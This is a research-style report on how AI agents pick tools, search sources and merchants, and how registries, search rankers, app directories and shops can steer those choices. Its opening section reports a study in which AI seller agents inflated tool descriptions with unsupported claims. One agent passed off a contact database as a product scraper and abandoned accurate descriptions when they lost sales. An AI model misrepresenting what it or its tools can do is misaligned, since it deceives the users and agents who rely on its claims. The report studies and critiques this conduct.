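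Two of the measures separate dishonesty from inaccuracy. An unsupported claim is a field that the description lists but the seller's own output record lacks. An overclaimed field is one that the tool returns for fewer than half of the products. Suppose a description lists price, rating, brand and stock, but the seller's record contains only price and rating. The tool returns ratings for 10 of the 30 products and never returns brand or stock. The description then has two unsupported claims (brand and stock) and three overclaimed fields (brand, stock and rating). The rating claim is inaccurate, but the seller had some reason to believe it because its record contains a rating.

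All five seller models claimed more fields over time, including fields that their tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation. It stayed mild for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 unsupported claims, compared with about 0.5 in the vendors' original Amazon descriptions.

Mild toolflation did buyers little harm because sellers mostly added fields that did appear in their output records, which helped buyers tell the capable tools apart. In 11 of the 16 markets with these four models, buyers answered more questions at the end than at the start, and their success fell by no more than seven points in any market. Some good sellers still lost business. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, the best tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 21%, but the lost share went to other tools that could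 answer the questions.

With the fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the descriptions stopped being informative. The final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 unsupported claims each, and sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools. One of the ten tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the questions. After a few rounds, its agent began describing it as a product scraper, and buyers chose it up to 53 times per round. The agent twice returned to an accurate description, and both times no buyers chose the tool until the agent copied its competitors again.

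Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, so they usually took the first one listed. Because the order was random, their choices were close to random. Success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, and on Instagram from 77% to 40%. Five of the six authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious reason to make this model look bad.

Tang and colleagues repeated the Amazon market with Claude Code as the buyer and found that one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools actually return was enough to prevent the collapse. Buyers' success rate in the later rounds was 94%, compared with 41% under the original instruction and 30% when sellers were told that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers stayed restrained under all three instructions. However, vendors write their own sellers' instructions and may prefer to omit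 the sentence requiring accurate descriptions.

The experiment probably overstates the damage in one respect, because buyers could not switch tools after a failure, and each question started a new session, so they never learned which sellers had misled them. A real agent might get the answer from a second tool, losing only time and money. All ten sellers in a market also used the same model, so it is unclear how much harm one or two exaggerating sellers would do among more restrained ones.

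### Three possible fixes

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and that the listener can't verify. If every seller wants to be chosen regardless of what its tool can do, good and bad sellers have reason to make the same claims, and buyers learn nothing from the claims. Tang and colleagues point out that this theory predicts toolflation. Four of the five models stopped well short of the predicted outcome, so buyers were protected only by the sellers' restraint and not by the market's rules. A registry could change those rules in several ways.

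**Structured capability fields** would replace free text with entries such as "maximum file size: 5 MB". Wang's results support this for small models that compare numeric limits, especially if the registry also hides the sales text and requires common units. But fields would not prevent false content. The worst descriptions in *Toolflation* were already mostly lists of named fields, and moving "brand" and "stock" from a sentence into a form would not make the tool return them. Wang did not test how a registry could verify the entries.

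Listing tools in random order would stop one provider from getting most of the calls just because it comes first. Shopping agents have position biases too. Randomising makes competition between equally good tools fairer, but it doesn't help the user find a better one. In Tang and colleagues' study, buyers' success collapsed even though every list was shuffled.

A registry with good information about quality might help users more by listing the best tool first than by randomising the order. That would work with models that favour the first position but could backfire with a model that favours the second. The registry also may not control the order, since the assistant's software can rearrange the results before the model reads them. Randomisation therefore has to happen at the last step before the model chooses.

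**Published performance records** deal with false claims by making claims verifiable. Tang and colleagues propose that platforms that run the tools show what each one actually returned next to its description. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why voluntary disclosure can work when claims are verifiable. The ten Amazon tools could answer 28% of the questions on average, so the provider of the best tool, at 92%, would gain by publishing its record. The other nine would then average about 21%, so the provider of the second-best tool, at 83%, would want to publish too. The remaining eight would average about 13%, and the process would continue until the lack of a published record was itself a bad sign.

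This depends on buyers treating a missing record as a bad sign, and nobody has tested whether language models do. The records must also measure the right thing. Success rates from live use could penalise a good tool that gets the hardest questions, while sellers could tune their tools to a fixed test. Testing is cheap for tools that only look things up (the 600 runs behind *Toolflation* cost $8.94), but it is much harder for tools that book rooms or send money, because each realistic test has consequences.

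Of the three, performance records would help most against the failure in *Toolflation*, and structured fields against the praise in Wang's experiments. The two work well together because a field is easier to check than a sentence. Random order is a useful safeguard when the listings give the model no better basis for choosing.

### Whether a registry would adopt them

The official registry has no paid placements to protect. It maintains the standard format for server listings, so it could add structured fields for capabilities and limits. But it does not run the tools, so it has no performance data of its own, and its working group has ruled out ranking tools.

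A directory that sells prominence has a weaker incentive to randomise its listings or publish performance records. It cannot sell a week at the top if the order is random. Performance records could reduce the value of a paid badge, and they would do the most damage to weak tools, which may most need to buy attention. Users who pay nothing also have little to withdraw if the directory disappoints them.

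Charging users changes this, as in Hagiu and Jullien's model of intermediaries. PolicyLayer, a registry that grades the security risks of MCP servers, licenses its data, normally for $499 a month. Customers who pay for accurate risk grades can cancel if the grades are wrong. The same business model could support records of how well tools perform.

A store that takes a share of usage fees has mixed incentives. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, bad descriptions can increase the store's income for a while. At a 30% success rate, an agent that keeps trying needs roughly three calls per answer instead of about one. The store loses money only when users notice the cost and leave. It would have a stronger reason to publish performance records if it earned nothing on failed calls.

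The companies behind AI assistants may have the most to gain, because users blame the assistant when a tool fails. Some already have the means. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes the company's own registry, which builds on the official one. A company with its own registry can remove sales text, shuffle equivalent tools and track which calls succeed, without waiting for the directories to act. It also decides which providers to list, and some of those providers may compete with its own products.

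## Search and retrieval: which sources reach the agent

If the Lisbon user has not connected a travel tool, the agent has to search the web. Software turns the request into search queries, collects candidate pages, reorders them and copies parts of a few into the agent's context. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, notes that website owners generally can't see which pages an AI search product retrieved or how it scored them. Users can't either, because they see only the sources the answer cites.

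In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to small OpenAI and Google models, 13 times on 11 days, through the companies' developer APIs. They got a better view of the search process because OpenAI's API returned the queries its model had written and an ordered list of the pages it had found. The consumer version of ChatGPT may behave differently.

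### From one sentence to a few passages

The model first decides whether to search, and if it does, it rewrites the request. OpenAI's model wrote about four queries per question, kept 43% of the user's words and produced different queries almost every time. It added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of its queries. It put a brand into its queries 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise. A model that associates hotels with Booking.com might search for "Booking.com Lisbon under 200 euros", which puts a guesthouse with its own website at a disadvantage. The company behind the model controls this step through training and instructions.

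The search service then looks for matches in its index, its stored copy of the web. A page outside the index cannot reach the agent. Some pages are missing because their owners block AI crawlers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Google's Gemini never cited across thousands of queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini may train on a site's content or use it in answers. Tripadvisor and Yelp had blocked it too, so an agent that relied on Gemini's search in December 2025 would probably have chosen a hotel without Tripadvisor's reviews.

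Publishers block crawlers partly because AI companies take their content and send few readers back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and lets sites charge for access. Cloudflare had found that Anthropic crawled 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back.

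AI companies can regain access to blocked content by paying for licenses. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) lists OpenAI's agreements with News Corp, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and others, and warns that smaller sites struggle to get paid for their content. The New York Times blocks Google-Extended, but *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists a deal it signed with Amazon in 2025. Two equally capable agents could therefore read different newspapers because of contracts their users don't know about.

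Next, a second model scores and reorders the candidates. Whoever runs this model chooses the ranking weights and can favour popular sites, advertisers or their own properties. The search service usually runs it, though an agent's developer can add another round of reranking. Qiu and Mei note that researchers have also proposed auctions for retrieved passages.

Finally, the software copies passages from the top pages into the model's context. If it copies only the opening paragraphs, the model won't see a price at the bottom of the page. The order of the passages can also affect which sources the model cites. When Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders, OpenAI's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Google's model cited sources about equally often in every position.

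### How the best room disappears

Suppose a search for the Lisbon request returns 50 pages and the agent will read five. The guesthouse from the earlier example matches the request better than any other page. The reordering model bases 70% of its score on relevance and 30% on the popularity of the site. These are six of the 50 pages, and the other 44 score lower:

| Page | Relevance | Popularity | Rank by relevance | Combined score | Final rank |
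|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesthouse's own site | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.674 | 6 |
| Large booking site | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.915 | 1 |
| Second booking site | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.858 | 2 |
| Travel magazine | 0.80 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.815 | 3 |
| Hotel chain | 0.78 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.786 | 5 |
| Review site | 0.75 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.789 | 4 |

The guesthouse drops from first to sixth, so the agent never reads about it. The agent picks the best room from the five pages it reads, but the user is still 25 euros worse off, the same shortlist loss as in the earlier example.

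An auditor could read all of the agent's reasoning and find accurate prices, a fair comparison and no sign of this loss. To detect it, the auditor would need the list of 50 pages and their scores before and after reordering.

Even those scores would not show why the search company gave popularity a weight of 30%. The guesthouse would have stayed in the top five if the weight had been less than about 18%. The company could defend the higher weight on the grounds that well-known sites are less likely to be scams, but that weight also helps large booking sites, which may be among its biggest advertisers.

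### Renting a search engine

Few companies that build agents have their own web index, so most rent one. They can buy search separately or together with a model, as Chen and Koudas did. The supplier determines what they can inspect. OpenAI's service showed Chen and Koudas an average of 26 pages per question, and the model cited three of them. Google's service returned the queries and the sources it had used, but no ranked list, so a developer could not tell whether the guesthouse had ranked sixth or had never been in the index. OpenAI's list is more helpful, but it omits pages dropped before it was made.

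Competition between search suppliers may not solve this. Kim and colleagues describe how the routers that choose a search service learn from cost, speed and accuracy, so early results can influence which supplier gets the traffic later. Such a router would treat the Lisbon search as a success, because it was fast and cheap and every fact in the answer was correct. It would then send more searches to the supplier that left out the guesthouse.

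### What AI search products cite

Researchers have mostly studied citations, because those are visible. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) warns that the source list shown with an answer does not reveal which sources the system considered but left out. Citation studies therefore measure the end of the process, and researchers have to guess at the earlier steps.

AI answers draw many of their citations from a small number of sites, but ordinary search results can be even more concentrated. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The 100 most-cited sites received 57% of the summaries' citations. The top 100 sites in the first pages of ordinary results for the same searches had 72% of the links. Concentration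 also varies between AI products. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured it with the Gini index, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if one site gets nearly all of them. ChatGPT scored 0.65 and Microsoft's Copilot 0.49.

AI search also tends to use different pages from ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They measured overlap as the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either list:

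| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google's first page | 18% |
| Gemini and Google's first page | 16% |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 11% |
| AI Overviews, same query run twice | 66% |
| Google's first page, same query run twice | 78% |

The last two rows, which come from a sample of 100 queries, show that random variation can't explain the differences between the three Google products. It could explain more of the difference for ChatGPT. In Chen and Koudas's data, two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages.

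Xu and colleagues report a much higher figure, with about 70% of the domains cited in AI Overviews also appearing on Google's first page. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues checked only whether each cited website appeared in the ordinary results, not whether the same page did. If an AI Overview cites the same sites as Google's first page but a different page from each, the overlap is 100% by their measure and zero by Grossman's.

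Low overlap can be good for users, since an agent that reads beyond the usual results might find the guesthouse. Xu and colleagues found that cited sites missing from Google's first page were slightly more credible on average than those that appeared there. Health searches give more reason for concern. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary search did, and government health services and academic health systems less often.

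### Whether search companies favour their own

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube, both owned by Google, for more queries than ordinary Google Search did, while most other large sites appeared less often. This pattern is consistent with self-preferencing but does not prove it. A system that writes summaries may need different material from one that ranks links, and a video might answer a practical question better than a web page. Grossman and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and limited to one point in time.

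In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, YouTube was the most-cited site, with 5.5% of citations. But platforms for user-made content, including YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, made up only 14% of citations, compared with 50% of first-page links. YouTube could still have had a larger share of citations than of first-page links, with the other platforms losing share.

A similar pattern appears in China. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) compared ten AI search platforms and found that only Wenxin cited articles from Baijiahao. Baidu owns both. Baidu may be favouring its own articles, or its competitors may be unable to crawl them. In the second case Baidu would still benefit, but because competitors can't index the articles rather than because Wenxin ranks them higher.

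Grossman and colleagues found that sites that block Google-Extended were cited less by AI Overviews than by ordinary search, even after accounting for the sites' popularity and subject. Google says that this setting has no effect on AI Overviews. Google might be penalising these sites, or they may have something else in common, such as paywalls.

The claim that AI companies favour licensed partners has even less evidence. No published study appears to have measured whether a publisher gets more citations after signing a deal. Citation counts alone might also miss an advantage, because a source can influence an answer that does not cite it. Reddit has had a partnership with OpenAI since 2024, and Chen and Koudas found that OpenAI's model often retrieved Reddit threads but rarely cited them. At the same position in the list, a Reddit thread had about 0.3 times the odds of being cited.

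To prove favouritism, a researcher would have to change only a source's owner and see whether its ranking changed. Chen and Koudas came close to this test for the final step, when the model reads its sources. They showed models product descriptions and third-party reviews with publisher and brand names either visible or hidden. Revealing the publishers' names changed the models' product rankings only slightly more than repeating the same prompt did, while revealing the brands had a much larger effect. If a company favours its own publications, the preference is therefore more likely to enter during retrieval, where outsiders cannot run this kind of test.

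### Writing pages for AI search

Website owners can also influence what agents read through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing a page so that AI search products cite it more often or use more of its content. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in a paper presented in 2024, which reported visibility gains of up to 40%.

According to Martinez, that figure comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. They measured visibility as the share of the answer's words attributed to a source, with earlier words counting more. Adding quotations raised the rewritten source's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. The rewritten page was already in the model's context, so the experiment did not test whether rewriting would help a search service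 find it. Other sources could also lose visibility as a result. When sources added citations, visibility rose 115% for the fifth-ranked source but fell 30% for the first.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025) later found that most methods of this kind were largely ineffective, and that traditional efforts to rank a page higher in the model's context worked much better. The methods' gains also shrank as more sites adopted them. Among the studies he reviewed, Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect on whether several AI search products find a page at all.

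Chen and Koudas explain why common advice on getting cited can seem to work. In 396,188 citations collected over 90 days, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. The advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, because popular websites use these blocks more often. Page speed, summary boxes and author information showed the same pattern.

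Relevance did hold up. On the same website, pages received about 15% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely a paragraph matched users' questions. This is an association, but it fits how retrieval works. A guesthouse that writes "double rooms under 200 euros in central Lisbon" is easier for the agent to find.

Page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site, while how often and how high OpenAI's own search ranked a page explained 32%. Small sellers may therefore gain more from appearing on other people's websites than from changing their own pages. In a second dataset about little-known software vendors, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited a third-party page that mentioned the vendor. A vendor could pay for such a page, and the agent might mistake it for an independent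 recommendation.

### Competition cases

Regulators have more access than researchers because they can demand internal documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, including its flight, train and lodging search, more favourably than rivals' services. This breaches the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms. The finding is much stronger evidence of self-preferencing than a citation count, though it does not establish why AI Overviews cite YouTube.

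The Commission is also investigating AI Overviews. On 31 October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups had submitted new evidence from the product's French launch in July. Fines could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the content it uses in AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues note that US courts have acknowledged harm to publishers in ongoing antitrust proceedings.

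Britain has gone further with binding rules. Publishers could previously keep their content out of AI Overviews only with settings that also affected how their pages appeared in ordinary search. In June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let them opt out without losing search ranking, and Google said it would offer the controls worldwide (Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The authority also required Google to rank ordinary results objectively (Saran (2026), in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). A third rule, on user choice, was still pending on 5 November (Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

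These remedies mainly protect publishers, whose interests can differ from those of an agent's user. Each publisher that opts out leaves the agent with fewer sources. Payment would encourage publishers to stay, but having to pay for each source it used would give Google a new reason to prefer free ones, including its own.

More competition between search services could help users, because an agent could check one service's results against another's. In July the Commission also ordered Google to share search data with competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that AI chatbots qualify for five years of access to daily records, at prices based on cost. But people mostly click on the results Google puts near the top, so a competitor that learns from those clicks may leave out the same guesthouse.

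## App stores, shopping platforms and checkout

The Portuguese company with the guesthouse search service can also apply to ChatGPT's own directory instead of waiting for an agent to find it in a registry or a web search. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI now calls the directory's entries plugins, and each contains an MCP server, a set of skills or both.

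### Getting into the directory

The company first verifies its identity. It then submits its server's connection details, testing guidelines, the text for its directory page and a list of countries. If the plugin needs a login, the company must also give reviewers a demo account with sample data.

The rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are much stricter than those of the official MCP Registry. A description must match what the tool does. It can't compare the plugin with other products, make unverifiable claims or tell the model to prefer one plugin over another. Tool names can't contain words like "best" or "official", and plugins can't show ads. These rules would ban most of the praise that Wang tested, as well as the contact-details database described as a product scraper in *Toolflation*. The rules are harder to enforce, because a tool that returns a rating for only a third of products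 could easily pass a short test on sample data.

Two of the rules could keep out services that users would want. One is that plugins should do something ChatGPT can't already do. This reduces clutter but also gives OpenAI grounds to refuse a better version of its own shopping search. The other is that OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to other companies' services. A plugin that compares prices on Booking.com and Expedia would therefore need permission from both, and neither has much reason to help users shop around. The guesthouse company avoids this problem if it has its own contracts with guesthouses.

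### Which app the assistant suggests

Users can call a connected plugin by name or choose it from a menu, but the assistant has more influence when they just ask for a room in Lisbon. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was experimenting with suggesting apps based on the conversation, how people use each app and the user's preferences. By the following autumn, this was becoming central to the product. Сизов's Ukrainian report *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that ChatGPT would suggest an app during a conversation whenever it recognised that one could help. The user can then connect the app without leaving the chat. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) describes the same strategy.

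OpenAI's guidelines say that plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for better placement in the directory or for suggestions in conversations. They don't explain how OpenAI measures utility or satisfaction. Developers in the forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?* complained that they had to guess why some apps appeared more often than others, and one had received no traffic. A reply in another thread, *Openai Apps and how they will work (has it been disclosed)*, listed four signals: the conversation, the tool's name and description, any brands the user mentions, and whether the user has connected the app before.

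If these signals carry much weight, they favour Booking.com, because it has more users than the guesthouse company, people mention it by name, and many have already connected it. The guesthouse service may then never appear, even though nobody has paid to exclude it.

Anthropic's 2025 rules for Claude's connectors were similar to OpenAI's. A tool's description had to match exactly what the tool did, and a server could not interfere with Claude's use of other servers. Anthropic also banned connectors that moved money or carried out financial transactions for users. Booking.com's connector fits that rule because it sends users to Booking.com's website to pay.

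Phone makers' assistants rely on apps that people have already installed. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let an app declare actions, such as finding a hotel room, that the phone's assistant can call. The phone's app store therefore limits which apps people can install, and their earlier downloads limit which ones the assistant can use. Apple and Google charge app store commissions mainly on digital goods, so they don't earn one on a hotel booking. But they have their own maps and payment services, so self-preferencing is a more likely problem here than paid promotion.

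### How an order reaches the merchant

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with a feature called Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explains how it worked. Suppose a user in the United States wanted a lamp that cost $100:

1. ChatGPT showed a selection of lamps, and the user tapped "Buy" on one of them.
2. The user confirmed the order, the delivery address and the payment method.
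3. ChatGPT sent these details to the merchant's system, which accepted or declined the order.
4. The merchant charged a payment token that was valid only for that merchant and that amount.
5. The merchant shipped the lamp and remained responsible for returns and customer support.

The merchant also paid OpenAI a fee. Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales* and the news site The Keyword both reported that it was 4%, or $4 for the lamp. Merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify paid this on top of Shopify's own charges.

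OpenAI removed this short-lived form of Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Three weeks later the company said the first version had not been flexible enough, as TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports. Merchants still use the protocol, but now mainly to send their product catalogues to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) presents this use as a way to help people work out what to buy. Shoppers then complete the purchase on the merchant's website.

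Google's Universal Commerce Protocol is the main competitor, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*. Google introduced it in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Target and other retailers. A merchant publishes a file on its website that lists what its systems support, such as checkout or discount codes. An agent reads the file and places the order in a format the merchant's systems can process. The merchant remains the legal seller here too.

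This is where the main services stood in late 2026:

| Service | Status | Fee to the assistant's company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT product results | Live, with payment on the merchant's site | The reported 4% applied only to checkout inside ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT Instant Checkout | Removed in March, though OpenAI's plugin guidelines still describe a beta for selected marketplaces | 4% of the sale |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Launched on 13 November for Pro subscribers in the US | None to start |
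| Google AI Mode and Gemini | Live | No additional fee, as of spring 2026 |

The two protocols just carry the order once someone has chosen a merchant, and the company behind the assistant still writes the rules for ranking merchants. But the protocols can affect the shortlist. OpenAI's *Using shopping research in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT already receives product data from Shopify merchants, while others can send their own feed. A small shop that doesn't use Shopify and has no developer may therefore appear with an outdated price, or not at all. The new Business Hub, described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026), should help by letting verified businesses edit their own catalogues, prices and availability in ChatGPT.

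### Whether offering checkout affected the ranking

OpenAI's 2025 announcement seems to contradict itself. It says that Instant Checkout items "are not preferred in product results", but the next sentence includes whether a merchant has enabled Instant Checkout among the factors ChatGPT considers when several merchants sell the same product.

Both statements can be true because ChatGPT makes two rankings. It first ranks lamps to choose which ones to show, then ranks the shops that sell the chosen lamp. Checkout affected only the second ranking.

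Suppose one shop sold the lamp for $95 without Instant Checkout and another sold it for $99 with it. Some users would pay the extra $4 to avoid filling in a form, and OpenAI said that it used these factors to improve the user experience. But OpenAI would also have earned $3.96 from a sale by the second shop and nothing from a sale by the first. An auditor who saw the second shop ranked higher could not tell whether convenience or the fee was the reason. To find out, someone would have to change the fee while keeping Instant Checkout available.

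OpenAI's more recent help pages, including *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, no longer mention checkout. The factors they list are availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. OpenAI also describes the results of its shopping research feature as organic, meaning nobody paid for them, though a merchant may have to allowlist OpenAI on its website to be sure of appearing.

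Plugins also can't charge people more for buying through ChatGPT, which affects who would bear the cost if commissions returned. The rule protects users from a surcharge but would also hide the commission from them. A merchant that made a quarter of its sales through ChatGPT and paid 4% on them would have to raise all its prices by about 1% to recover the cost. People who never use ChatGPT would then pay part of its commission, and ChatGPT users would save nothing by switching to an assistant that charged merchants less.

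### What the user approves

In November 2026, OpenAI gave its personal agents, called dots, a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the agent never has access to the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time.

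These checks protect the user against a wrong item, a wrong price or a stolen card number. They do much less against steering, because they don't reveal that another shop sells the same $99 lamp for $95. Some shops are missing simply because they ban outside agents.

OpenAI isn't taking a share of these purchases for now, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), which cites CNBC. This removes the most obvious reason for OpenAI to favor one shop over another, but ownership could provide another reason. Amazon, one of the shops that OpenAI's agents might recommend, announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, according to Forrester. There is no evidence that this has affected any recommendation, though a fee schedule would not show it if it had.

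### When the shop runs the agent

Amazon's own agent, Alexa for Shopping, has a much more direct conflict. Amazon sells its own products, charges other sellers commissions and advertising fees, and runs an agent that can also buy from outside shops. Suppose a user wants a kettle worth 50 euros to them, and three equally good ones are available. The figures are invented:

| Kettle | Price | User's surplus | Amazon earns |
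|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own brand | 40 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Marketplace seller on Amazon | 38 | 12 | 5.70 |
| Outside shop | 35 | 15 | 0 |

Amazon and the user rank the options in opposite order. If Amazon would lose 400 euros in future profit from a user who discovered the steering, it would gain by recommending its own kettle instead of the outside shop's as long as the chance of discovery was below 2.5%.

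Amazon has reasons for restraint. A household that orders every week is worth far more than 400 euros, and Amazon's data on returns and late deliveries could make its agent better at judging products than an outside agent. The user can't see how much each of these considerations affects the agent's recommendations.

An agent that is independent of Amazon still reads a page Amazon has arranged when it shops there. Amazon decides the order of the products and which ones get a badge like "Overall Pick". Experiments can measure how much these decisions influence an agent.

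### What agents buy in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES and had three models shop there. They copied eight products from Amazon in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent saw all eight products in a category, arranged in two rows of four, and had to put one in the cart that would suit a typical person.

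For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added "Sponsored" labels, "Overall Pick" labels and warnings that only a few were left. The random assignment allows the comparison that Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence requires.

Allouah and colleagues then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score, U. The chance that the agent picks product j is

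**P(j) = exp(U(j)) / sum of exp(U(k)) over all eight products**

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being picked by 2.89. If the agent would otherwise pick a product 10% of the time from a set of eight, the badge raises its odds from 10 to 90 to 28.9 to 90, or a 24.3% chance.

The published estimates also show how eight identical products would sell in different places. If position didn't matter, each would have a 12.5% chance.

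| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, 1st | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, 3rd | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, 4th | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but the best position within it differs between models. A shop that wanted to sell its best position would therefore have to know which model was shopping.

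The labels had very different effects. For a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, the chances became:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled as an ad and much more likely to choose one the platform endorsed. The ad penalty is too small to protect users if paying for an ad also buys a better position. For Claude, moving one of eight identical products from the bottom right corner to second place in the top row raises its chance of being chosen from 4.5% to 27%. With a "Sponsored" label in the new position, the chance is still about 24%.

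Allouah and colleagues also converted the effects into prices. With Claude, a seller that gained the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 92% more without losing sales, so a 20-euro lamp could cost about 38 euros. The figure was 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini. These figures are probably extrapolations, because the researchers kept their price changes small. Even so, a platform that earns a percentage of each sale could profit from giving the badge to expensive products.

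The agents also missed small advantages. When eight products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the others 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so about 15% of the time. GPT-4.1 also missed the cheapest product about 9% of the time when the price difference was slight. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes.

The position effects and the trust in badges remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshots with a plain list of product data, similar to what an agent might receive through a commerce protocol. The layout of the web page therefore doesn't fully explain them. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the position effects. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position effect remained.

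### Sellers who rewrite their listings

In a further experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave one seller in each category its own AI assistant. The assistant saw the page and every product's market share, and suggested a new description for its client's product. It was not allowed to invent features. The researchers ran 200 purchases before the change and 200 after, with the products in the same shuffled positions.

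The rewrite raised the seller's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. It made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. In the other six, it added between 9 and 24 points, with the largest gain for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini.

These gains are much smaller than the effects of praise in Wang's tool listings, where the two options differed in only one respect. The agents in ACES could also see prices, ratings and reviews, which a seller can't rewrite. Only one seller per category had an assistant, so unlike *Toolflation*, the ACES experiment doesn't show what happens when every seller can rewrite its description.

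### From the mock shop to a real one

ACES measures what a platform could achieve with these methods, but contains no evidence that any platform uses them against agents. It also measures the agents' choices rather than any resulting losses to the user.

ACES assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, so it contained no information about quality there, but on Amazon it may contain some. An agent with no other knowledge of its user's needs could reasonably treat the badge as a recommendation. Whether this harms the user depends on how honestly the platform awards it.

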